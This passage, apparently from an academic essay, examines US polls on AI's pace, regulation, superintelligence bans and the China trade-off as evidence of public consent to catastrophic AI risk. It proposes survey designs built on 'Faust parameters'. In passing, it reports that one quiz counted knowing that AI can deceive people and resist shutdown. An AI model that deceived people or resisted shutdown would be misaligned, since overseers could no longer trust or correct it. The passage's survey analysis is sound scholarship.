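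Sampling error is too small to overturn any of the large majorities in the table, though it is larger than the simple formula for a random sample implies. For AP-NORC's 2,140 people, that formula gives a margin of 2.1 points, but AP-NORC reports 2.9. Weighting the answers makes a sample less precise, so pollsters multiply the simple margin by the square root of the design effect. Annenberg's design effect of 1.67 raises its margin from 2.7 points to 3.5. The Future of Life Institute seems not to have made this adjustment, since the 2.2 points it reports is what the simple formula gives for 2,000 people. With Annenberg's design effect, its margin would be about 2.8.

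Universities, news organizations and research centres sponsored most of these surveys. The Associated Press and NORC funded their centre's polling themselves in 2025 (AP-NORC, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, however, campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and published its survey results three days before it released its public call for one. Hardin quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark apparently got this number by subtracting from 100 the 5 percent who wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". His figure therefore includes people who were unsure and about 11 percent who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

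The AI Policy Institute, which does research and polling on advanced AI for policymakers, also presents its results as a case for binding rules. So the two organizations in the table that asked about conditions on superintelligence both have a position on it. That is a reason to read their questions closely, but not to dismiss the answers, especially since sponsors without a campaign found similar majorities on pace and regulation.

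### Wanting AI to slow down

The polls on the pace of AI development agree more closely than they first appear to. YouGov found 71 percent saying "too fast" in early May 2026, but 65 percent when it asked a similar question three weeks later. Opinion probably did not shift that quickly. The answers in the first poll add up to 100 percent, which leaves nobody unsure, while those in the second add up to 88 percent. Among people who gave an opinion, 71 percent said "too fast" in the first poll and 74 percent in the second. The same calculation gives 75 percent for Pew and 65 percent for AP-NORC. AP-NORC's headline figure therefore matches Pew's partly by coincidence, because Pew's respondents could say they were not sure.

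In Quinnipiac's March poll, which asked a different question, 51 percent said that AI was moving faster than they had expected, but people can be surprised by a technology's speed and still be pleased about it.

Many people's reasons for thinking AI is moving too fast have nothing to do with catastrophe. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about the AP-NORC poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentions the film *Terminator* and says he can do nothing to control AI. About eight in ten adults in the poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In a YouGov poll, only 22 percent of Americans agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds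 artificial superintelligence, and 50 percent disagreed. People can disagree with that statement and still think the danger is large, since even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent should disagree with it.

People who want slower development may also be willing to accept a very large risk. Someone who accepts Bostrom's model might want to wait about nine years and then launch superintelligence despite a 19 percent risk that it would kill everyone. If companies planned to launch next year, that person would tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Someone else might be content with the pace only because they think AI is harmless, and might refuse even a 1 percent risk if they believed there was one.

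CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports from a September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. We would expect both results if many people see a danger but would still rather have AI than go without it. A Fox News poll in December 2025 also found that a majority of every group it examined favored a slower pace, with women, Democrats and voters under 30 the most cautious.

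A defender can therefore say that a poll on pace doesn't show that people refuse the risk, but can't count these respondents as supporters of the present course. If people would accept the risk only after more years of safety research, a company that goes ahead without that research is imposing a larger risk than the one they would accept.

### Wanting more regulation

Most people who want more regulation do not want to end AI development, and some are enthusiastic about it. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans what effect AI would have on the country over the next ten years, and whether the government had done too little to regulate it. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 83 percent of those who expected a very negative effect said "too little", as did 57 percent of those who expected equal good and bad, and 43 percent of those who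 expected a very positive effect. Of all respondents, 57 percent thought that AI would be good for medical research.

People held this combination of views before ChatGPT was released. Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found that more Americans supported developing AI than opposed it, and that an overwhelming majority thought AI and robots needed careful management.

Regulation can also mean different things. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI in August 2026. But when Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, about as many as chose state governments (26 percent) or Congress (24 percent). Only about one in ten wanted no regulation. When the AI Policy Institute offered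 a choice between safety standards led by government and standards led by companies, respondents preferred government by 62 to 24 percent. Its respondents also preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65 to 22 percent, so light rules would probably not satisfy most of the people who ask for regulation.

Many people who want more regulation of AI doubt that the government will do it well. In Pew's survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or none in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Quinnipiac found a month later that 74 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. If both government figures hold for the whole population, at least 41 percent of adults (74 + 67 − 100) want more regulation but have little or no confidence in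 the government to regulate effectively. This matters for consent because some people might accept the risks of AI only if the government regulates it well. If they think it won't, they have not accepted the risks they face.

### Conditions on superintelligence, and bans

The Future of Life Institute asked more directly about the technology that could cause a catastrophe. Its respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which it used to mean much the same as superintelligence. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description, which listed things such systems might do, from making scientific discoveries to improving themselves. It also said that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

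Asked how development should proceed, 30 percent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and about 34 percent said it should be developed only after someone had confirmed that it could be made safe and controllable. These two groups make up the 64 percent in the table. Another 16 percent favoured going ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the pollster classed 16 percent as ambiguous. Respondents were less opposed to "expert-level AI", which would match skilled humans across many tasks. Only 17 percent wanted nobody ever to develop it, and 40 percent wanted proof of safety and control first.

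A person who says "not until it is safe" is refusing for now. If the risk is as high as Amodei estimates, superhuman AI could hardly count as proven safe, so about two-thirds of these respondents would object to building it today. That is a much better reason to doubt that people would consent if asked than a complaint about speed. But the condition doesn't specify how safe is safe enough. One respondent might have meant that the chance of catastrophe must be zero, and another that it must be no higher than the chance of dying in a car crash. Both would have given the same answer, but only the second would consent to a small risk.

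The AI Policy Institute found an even larger majority, 82 percent, for holding back AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control. Respondents could only agree or disagree with a statement, not choose among several ways to proceed. The institute's questions about a ban are more informative because they made people choose between two policies. The ban would have stopped systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban, but only 21 percent did when the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, including measures to stop AI from evading human control or helping to make biological weapons. Most voters who prefer a ban to no regulation would therefore probably accept more powerful AI under such standards.

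Respondents treated data centres in much the same way. If the AI in a local data centre operated under no special rules, 57 percent would ban the centre, but only 38 percent would if the AI had to meet safety and other standards. People who prefer regulation to a ban may still reject the remaining danger, but it would be wrong to cite the 63 percent as unconditional opposition to more powerful AI.

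In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73 percent of respondents backed slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 percent backed an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. They rated each policy separately, so at least 37 percent must have supported both. These people may see the pause as a first step toward careful development, not as a permanent end to it. A minority of 30 percent said "never" to superhuman AI. Their answer is harder to reconcile with any consent claim, since they rejected superhuman AI even if it is safe.

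Most of these American respondents saw a benefit in superhuman AI. When the institute asked about reasons to develop it, 58 percent called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason. It is striking that 22 percent called this a bad reason, since Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk rests mostly on that benefit. Two-thirds thought the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 23 percent called it a bad reason. That is puzzling, because few of them can think that extinction would be fine. Some probably thought it too unlikely to take seriously, and others may have been confused by a question about reasons not to do something.

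### Do people who know more object less?

If people would consent once informed, opposition should fall as knowledge rises. The Future of Life Institute gave its respondents a quiz on what AI could already do. Among the 24 percent with the highest scores, 72 percent wanted no superhuman AI, or none until it was safe. The figure was 64 percent in the middle group and 49 percent among the 15 percent with the lowest scores. Better-informed people also valued some benefits more. For example, 91 percent of the top group thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68 percent of the bottom group.

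This is only modest evidence against the claim that people would consent if informed. The groups also differed in education and income, which could explain some of the gap. And the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who follow news about the dangers of AI would do well on those items and would also tend to be cautious, whether or not they knew much about its likely benefits.

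Support for unrestricted development was higher among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, at 46 percent, and among people who worked in AI or machine learning, at 52 percent. A defender of the hypothetical consent claim could treat these groups as the truly informed ones, although self-rated knowledge is a poor guide to actual knowledge and people who work in AI have jobs that depend on it. Support for unrestricted development was also relatively high, at 39 percent, among people with the lowest quiz scores.

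### How opinion has moved since 2023

Opinion has become more negative since 2025, but whether it is more negative than in 2023 depends on the question. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of people who said AI does more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. In 2026, 52 percent thought the harm and good were equal. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that negative views of AI in YouGov's polls rose from 34 percent to just over 50 percent over three years. YouGov's question, as it appears in its *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), is about the effects AI will have on society. People might increasingly fear AI's future effects without thinking that it has done more harm so far.

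Young adults' views have changed the most in Gallup's surveys. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026, which took them from being less critical of AI than older adults to being more critical. Since the figure for all adults barely changed over the same period, people aged 30 and over must on average have become slightly less negative.

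Surveys differ on whether young people are now the most worried about AI, and the results largely track how pollsters recruited their respondents. In the random samples of Pew, Annenberg and AP-NORC, young adults are more negative than older ones. But 73 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those aged 18 to 34. YouGov's younger respondents were also more comfortable with AI than its older ones. This may be because young people who volunteer for online surveys are unusually at ease with technology. The questions also differ, so this may not be the whole explanation, but a claim about which groups oppose AI needs a random sample.

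Quinnipiac asked several questions in identical words in April 2025 and March 2026. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent, and the share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate it rose from 69 to 74 percent. Opinion became more negative even though more people were using AI, with 51 percent having used it to research something, up from 37 percent. The share who thought they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI changed little, from 47 to 45 percent (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

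Annenberg's trend covers only a few months, but Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people both times. The share who said there was "too little" regulation rose from 65 percent in the spring to 68 percent in the summer, which could be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7. Opposition to new data centres near respondents' homes rose from 49 to 61 percent over the same months, so attitudes to local data centres can evidently change much faster than attitudes to regulation.

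Some apparent changes in opinion about AI are changes in opinion about politicians. Pew found that in 2024, under President Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026, with Donald Trump in office, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats. Rutgers found a similar reversal in confidence that AI would act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans, while the overall figure hardly moved. A Democrat who now says that AI is developing too fast might be happier with the same pace under a different president.

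### How much AI matters to people

Someone may think AI is moving too fast and still care much more about rent or health care, so their opposition could be sincere but give way easily when something they care about more is at stake. Three-quarters of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this forecast doesn't show where AI ranks among their own concerns. In Annenberg's summer survey, 76 percent had heard a moderate amount or more about AI. YouGov found that 19 percent expected it to affect their own lives a great deal and another 33 percent expected some effect, which suggests that AI still seems somewhat remote to many people.

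In AP-NORC's survey, about eight in ten respondents put high importance on human control and protecting workers as goals of AI policy. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. The public's priorities therefore differ from those a company in a race would have. But voters may struggle to express these priorities in the kind of elections Häggström calls for, because 39 percent of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well.

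### The rest of the world

All these surveys are of Americans, a small minority of the people at risk. If every American refused the risk, most of the world's people might still accept it, and the reverse is also possible. People elsewhere may not answer as Americans do. Some of the American results reflect local matters, such as distrust of Trump, the two parties' changing positions and the spread of data centres. Americans' answers about competing with China are no evidence of what Chinese people want. A person in a country with few doctors might also value AI's medical benefits more than the average American does, or trust foreign companies less. Anyone who claims that most of the world's people would accept the risk, or that most would refuse it, needs comparable surveys from China, India, Europe and elsewhere.

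### Which consent claim do the polls test?

Within the United States, these polls are mainly evidence about consent if asked, and some questions test it much better than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a poll finding a majority saying "too fast" is 0.9 if most Americans would refuse the risk of an AI catastrophe and 0.6 if most would accept it. The second probability is still fairly high because many people who accept the risk might want to delay it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, so finding that majority should lower a person's confidence in consent if asked from 50 percent to 40 percent.

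A majority for holding back superintelligence until it is safe should lower confidence more. People who would accept the present risk have less reason to demand proof of safety first, so 0.25 may be a fair probability for that result if people would consent when asked. If the probability is again 0.9 if they would not, confidence that they would consent falls from 50 to about 22 percent. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios would be a mistake, because a person who wants proof of safety will usually also think that development is too fast.

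The results are much weaker evidence about more idealized claims. Apart from the quiz scores, hardly anything in these surveys tests what people would say if they knew more, and nothing tests what they would say if they reasoned without error. Even as evidence of whether people would consent if asked, the surveys are seriously limited, because none of the questions in the table gives a probability of catastrophe. A respondent who would accept a 5 percent chance of catastrophe could give the same answers to every question as one who would refuse a chance of one in a thousand.

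## Surveys that weigh AI's risks against its benefits or against China

Anyone who consented to AI's risks would be accepting them together with its possible benefits, as a patient does when agreeing to an operation. A poll question that names only one side is therefore a poor test of consent. Respondents can easily agree that companies should prove their systems safe when the question mentions no drawback. A question that mentions that caution could delay medicines or give China a lead in AI is a better test, because respondents who still choose caution are knowingly giving something up.

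### Watching what people do, or asking them

Researchers were trying to measure acceptable risk decades before anyone polled the public about AI. Otway and Cohen's *Revealed Preferences* describes two methods, surveying people and inferring their preferences from recorded statistics.

In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr used statistics to infer what risks people accept. For activities such as driving, flying, hunting and smoking, he estimated the number of deaths per hour of exposure and the activity's dollar value to those who took part. He assumed that society had found a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, and therefore that people accepted the risks they were living with. He concluded that acceptable risk grows with about the third power of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous. He also concluded that people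 accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose an activity than when they have no choice.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues replied in 1978 by asking people directly. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters judge the benefits and present risk of 30 activities and technologies, and how much higher or lower than the present risk an acceptable risk would be. The members' ratings of present risk had little relation to their ratings of benefit, and they thought most of the present risks were too high. But the level of risk they considered acceptable rose with the benefits they saw.

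The two studies disagree about whether people accept the risks they live with. Starr's assumption fails if people don't know about a risk, can't avoid it, or have no other way to get to work. Fischhoff's respondents, however, could demand safer cars without paying for them. Both studies suggest that people will run a larger risk for a larger benefit, which helps a defender of AI development. Starr's finding about involuntary risks doesn't help, since hardly anyone at risk from an AI catastrophe chose to take part.

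Starr's method can't settle the question for AI. A society can find a tolerable speed limit by trial and error because most of its members survive the errors, but nobody would survive human extinction. Researchers therefore have to ask people, and the survey questions have to include what they would give up by being cautious.

### Caution or a lead over China

Opponents of strict rules in the United States often argue that caution would give China the lead in AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown for this reason.

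*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, a majority of 2,299 voters had preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. Most voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, so at least some must have held both views and chosen caution at the expense of something they valued.

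Other pollsters have offered similar choices. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* gives figures from March 2025. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports the Fox News poll of December 2025, which reached 1,001 voters chosen at random from a national voter file. TIME covered a poll of 1,040 people that the AI Policy Institute ran in June 2024. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording of its June 2026 questions. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people which policy they preferred before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

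| Survey | Cautious option | Fast option | Cautious to fast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | Use America's advantage to prevent any country from building powerful AI | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50 to 23 |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules, even if they slow innovation | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if AI risk increases | 62 to 20 |
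| Balara, December 2025 | Careful development, to manage risks | Rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 to 20 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | More government review of advanced models before release | No new reviews, and help for American companies to develop AI quickly | 69 to 19 |
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | Limits on rapid development | Rapid development | 66 to 19 |
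| America's New Majority Project, after considering China | Limits on development | Development as quickly as possible | 50 to 33 |

In every survey, more respondents chose caution than the alternative. The share choosing caution varies partly because the number of people who chose neither side varies. Almost nobody was undecided in the Fox News poll, but even among the voters Change Research surveyed, 76 percent of those who picked a side chose strict rules.

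The questions differ more in how clearly they state the downside of each option. Fox's careful option mentioned a benefit, managing risks, but no downside, so voters had to work out for themselves that care might let China pull ahead. Change Research stated a downside for each option, which makes its 62 percent better evidence than Fox's 80 percent.

Support for caution in the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll also depended on what the cautious option involved. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Only 50 percent chose caution when it meant using America's advantage to prevent any country from building such a system. That option goes much further than a careful approach, so the lower figure doesn't show that people found beating China more attractive.

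Even so, the China argument can change people's minds. In the America's New Majority Project poll, support for the fastest development rose by 14 points after respondents considered China, and support for limits fell by 16 points, about a quarter of its earlier level. The project cites the result as evidence that the threat of China can soften support for restrictions. But respondents considered only one side's argument. Reminding another group of the risk of extinction might have raised support for limits by as much. And although the poll's sponsor was looking for ways to weaken limits, they still led by 17 points after the reminder about China.

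Choosing caution over leading the world in AI is a sacrifice only for people who value that lead. In June 2026, 43 percent of Americans told Pew that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too or not at all important. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) also found that 36 percent thought China was already more advanced, while only 12 percent thought the United States was. Many voters therefore don't think the United States has the lead it would be "ceding" to China.

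A few results seem to concern this trade-off but don't measure it. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that campaigns for responsible use of AI. More people supported AI guardrails than thought it important to be ahead of China. But someone can hold both views, and the poll's headline finding doesn't show which goal that person would give up.

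Concern about China can also be a reason to support restrictions. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters in 2026 which goal mattered more, 71 percent chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, and 17 percent chose giving developers freedom to innovate. Voters also supported export controls by 64 to 16 percent after reading that the controls could hurt American companies. A voter who worries about China might therefore want strict security at AI companies and still oppose a race.

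All of these choices assume that American caution would make AI somewhat safer. If a Chinese company would build an equally dangerous system anyway, the United States might lose its lead without reducing the chance of catastrophe. A voter who believes this could choose speed without finding the risk acceptable. Another voter might choose caution only because they think it works. To find out whether people accept the risk, pollsters would need to tell them how each option would affect it.

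An international agreement would avoid much of the dilemma. According to Gallup, majorities of Americans favour multilateral cooperation in developing AI. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll supported shared safety standards with other countries by 55 to 26 percent, even after reading the objection that China might keep developing AI without restrictions. But in a survey by America's New Majority Project, 74 percent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Many people might therefore support a treaty while doubting that it would hold.

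### Speed against mistakes and lost breakthroughs

The consent claim usually assumes that people would accept AI's risks for the sake of cures, longer lives and wealth, which matter more to the claim than a lead over China. The 2025 Axios Harris 100 poll came closer to testing this assumption. Axios' *Americans to business* reports that 77 percent of Americans wanted companies to take their time and avoid errors, even if breakthroughs come later, while 23 percent wanted them to work quickly and accept some mistakes. In a Fox News poll, 80 percent of voters thought regulation should prioritize protecting the public's interests, and 19 percent chose promoting innovation.

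Who supports fast AI development seems to depend on the reward offered for it. In the Axios Harris poll, 9 percent of baby boomers favoured fast development, compared with 26 percent of Generation Z and 37 percent of millennials. In Fox's China question, however, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than young voters to support rapid development. This may be because older people care more about American leadership in AI, which 56 percent of people aged 65 and over in Pew's survey thought was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. So we can't infer a person's answer about China from their answer about breakthroughs.

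Neither side of the Axios Harris question describes the gamble in the consent claim. A "breakthrough" might be a cure for cancer or a better phone, and the delay might last a month or 30 years. In Bostrom's model, more people die if AI is delayed, so a respondent who accepted that model would want to know what was being delayed. "Mistakes" is just as vague, and most people probably wouldn't use the word for human extinction. Support for speed would rise if the benefit were more specific and fall if the danger were, but we can't tell from the 77 percent result which effect would be larger.

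A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026 did mention the danger. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17 percent who were almost certain that it could. Another 22 percent thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Yet only 48 percent agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify pausing its development. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58 percent wanted a pause and 28 percent wanted to continue because of the potential benefits. Among Trump voters, 44 percent wanted a pause and 40 percent wanted to continue.

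This is the most encouraging result for a defender in any of these polls. If two-thirds of respondents see at least a moderate chance and 48 percent want a pause, at least 18 percent see such a chance without endorsing a pause. Some may think the benefits are worth the risk. Others may be undecided or want strict rules instead, and a few may think a pause would fail. "Moderate" also has no fixed meaning, since one person might use it for 2 percent and another for 40. Giving respondents a number would remove that ambiguity.

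### The Faust parameter

Such a survey would measure people's Faust parameters. Häggström treats the parameter as the limit on the risk someone would accept from continued AI development in general. Aaronson's original definition, in *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), was narrower: the highest probability of existential catastrophe someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. His figure of up to 2 percent was therefore the risk he would accept for knowledge alone. Someone who would accept no risk to learn why the universe exists might accept a substantial risk to save a dying child.

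A person therefore has a different Faust parameter for each benefit *B*. This parameter, *F*(*B*), is the highest probability of catastrophe the person would accept in return for *B*. They accept the gamble when the actual probability, *p*, is no greater than *F*(*B*). A majority accepts when *F*(*B*) is at least *p* for more than half of the population.

The risk a person would accept is separate from the risk they think there is. Aaronson's readers confused the two, and one objected that nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below 30 percent, which would make his position inconsistent. In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson pointed out that his 2 percent was a threshold, not an estimate. He then put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent as well. He thought the race was at least as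 likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution. He was working on safety at OpenAI that year, so his threshold is a poor guide to the public's.

A poll could measure these thresholds by describing one benefit to everyone and giving random groups different probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented results, that researchers divided 2,500 people into five groups of 500:

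| Stated probability that everyone dies | Share who accept the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 64% |
| 1% | 56% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 14% |

With 500 people in each group, the margin of error would be at most about 4.4 points, so the results would still show a majority accepting a 1 percent risk and a majority refusing a 5 percent risk. The typical Faust parameter for this benefit would be between 1 and 5 percent. The claim of consent if asked would then be true if the risk were 1 percent and false if it were Amodei's 10 to 25 percent. A defender and a critic of the claim could agree on what the public would accept and argue only about how dangerous AI is.

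The question would have to cover the whole project because, as Häggström points out, small risks from successive releases add up. It would also have to specify who benefits and when. A second version could keep the probability fixed and vary the benefit, to find out whether people would run a larger risk for a cure for ageing than for higher incomes.

Surveys of this kind seem to be rare. The online vote in *Should we build ASI* gives a probability and a benefit, but visitors choose to take part, and all of them see the same 10 percent chance of extinction. The benefit combines perfect health, unlimited life and immense wealth, so you couldn't tell from a yes vote which of these persuaded the voter. None of the China or speed polls above gives a probability.

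Because of this gap, neither side has a poll to cite. A defender might predict that most people would accept a 5 percent risk in return for the end of disease, and a critic might predict that they would refuse. The polls on pace and caution make the critic's prediction more plausible, but they don't show how much risk people would accept. Researchers who want to try an emergency treatment on unconscious patients must first consult the public, and AI companies could easily pay for a national survey. They apparently haven't published one, which leaves them without the obvious evidence for any claim that people would agree, though it doesn't show that they expect a bad result.

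### Can people answer questions about tiny risks?

Such a survey would be useless if respondents ignored the numbers. Existing questions about the probability of extinction don't show whether they would, partly because the answer scales are too coarse. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) used a slider that started at 0 percent and moved in steps of 1 percent, so someone who believed the risk was one in a thousand had to either answer zero or overstate it at least tenfold.

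*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending an event at Harvard, who chose among ranges of probability. The median answer before the event was the range from 40 to 60 percent, which is too broad to detect differences of a point or two. In a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, who could write any number, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Part of the difference between the two surveys probably comes from who chose to attend the event.

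Differences between small probabilities matter when the possible loss is this large. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, while a 1 percent chance amounts to 80 million. He takes the first figure seriously but doesn't think it settles whether the risk is permissible, because philosophers still disagree about how to treat tiny chances of enormous losses. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much consumption a benevolent planner would give up to avoid extinction. In some versions of its model, the planner would give up at least a tenth every year to avoid even very small risks. Ordinary people may not agree with the planner, and a survey scale in whole percentages can't show whether they do.

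People's judgements about extinction may not connect with their other views. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI among their top two issues. The title is probably unfair to these voters, who may expect extinction centuries from now or think that no politician can prevent it. But some may have agreed that extinction was likely without thinking much about it, and they may not distinguish a 0.1 percent chance from a 1 percent chance either.

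Researchers can make small risks easier to judge by writing "1 in 1,000" instead of 0.1 percent and comparing it with a familiar danger, such as the roughly 1-in-100,000 risk that a healthy person dies from a general anaesthetic. They can also ask respondents which of two risks is greater, and report the results with and without those who answer wrongly. Showing different risks to randomly assigned groups then tests whether acceptance falls as the stated risk rises. A flat result would be harder to interpret, since people may refuse on principle whatever the risk.

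The dispute about AI may not require people to distinguish between very small probabilities. Amodei's estimate, the AI researchers' median and Aaronson's threshold all lie between 2 and 25 percent. Someone who can't tell one in 10,000 from one in 100,000 may still understand the difference between one in 50 and one in four. Very small probabilities would matter only if a company could make a good case that its risk was that small.

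### The missing middle

Even a carefully worded question about a gamble usually offers only two options, accept or refuse, which can hide a preference for a third. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, most voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, as the previous section reported, but 66 percent preferred mandatory standards to the ban. Voters also preferred standards to no regulation, by 78 percent to 8.

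If 78 percent chose standards over no regulation and 66 percent chose them over a ban, at least 44 percent (78 + 66 − 100) preferred standards to both alternatives. A pollster who offered only a ban or no regulation would have counted most of these people as supporters of one or the other. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, told TIME in 2024 that voters did not see stopping AI development as an option and thought it risky to give the industry free rein, so they wanted some "third way".

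Some of the 48 percent who agreed with a pause in the Politico poll might also have preferred slower development if the pollster had offered it. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* includes that option among four choices: accelerate AI progress, keep its present rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. But a middle option can also attract people who have no firm view and choose what sounds moderate, so adding one doesn't guarantee more accurate results.

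A more serious problem is that the institute's middle option promised to keep AI from evading human control, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for a system smarter than humans. A government that took this standard literally would have to forbid any such system until someone solved the problem, much as the ban would forbid more powerful systems until research proved them safe. Voters preferred standards to the ban by three to one, but they may have been choosing mostly between two descriptions of the same condition.

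If the government enforced the standards less strictly, some danger would remain, but voters who chose them may have thought they were choosing powerful AI with no risk of catastrophe. A defender who counts their answers as consent needs to ask them again and state the remaining risk in the question. The question could describe standards that delay superintelligence by ten years and reduce the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 1 percent. Respondents could then choose among launching now at 10 percent, launching later at 1 percent, and not launching at all.

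## How far answers depend on wording and change between interviews

In each of the China polls above, more people chose caution than speed. The polling firm Public First got the opposite result when it asked Americans whether their country should prioritize staying at the technological frontier or responsible development, even if the latter let countries like China take the lead. 43 percent chose the frontier and 35 percent chose responsible development. Wording may not be the only reason for the difference, since the polls also differed in sample and date. But a defender of AI development can fairly question how much a poll showing opposition proves if another question might have shown support.

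The size of a wording effect matters. If rewording a question reduces opposition from 70 to 60 percent, most people are still opposed, but if it reduces opposition from 60 to 40 percent, whether a majority is opposed depends on the pollster's choice of words.

### Why a person's answer changes

Between 1956 and 1960, researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed the same Americans three times. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and were making up answers on the spot. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

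If a share *s* of people have fixed opinions and everyone else flips a coin each time, the share who give the same answer in two interviews is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. If that share is 13/20, *s* is 0.3, so seven people in ten are flipping coins. Converse thought a model of this kind almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power.

Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people's answers might change between interviews because the questions were vague. A person with firm views could interpret the same question differently in 1956 and 1958. Many AI polls have this weakness, since "slowing down AI" could mean keeping chatbots out of schools or stopping work on superintelligence.

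In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that most people hold a mixture of favourable and unfavourable considerations about an issue, and answer survey questions from whichever come to mind. Someone interviewed twice about AI might think of a sick relative the first time and a lost job the second, and give different answers without having invented either.

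This theory can produce the same instability as Converse's coin flips. Suppose a person has many thoughts about AI, 70 percent of them unfavourable, and answers according to the majority of the first three that come to mind. The chance that this person opposes AI in a given interview is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78 percent. The chance of taking the same side in two interviews is 0.78² + 0.22², or about 66 percent, almost exactly Converse's 13 in 20. If everyone were like this, about a third of the public would switch sides between interviews, but every poll would still find about 78 percent opposed, and that figure would reflect what people really think.

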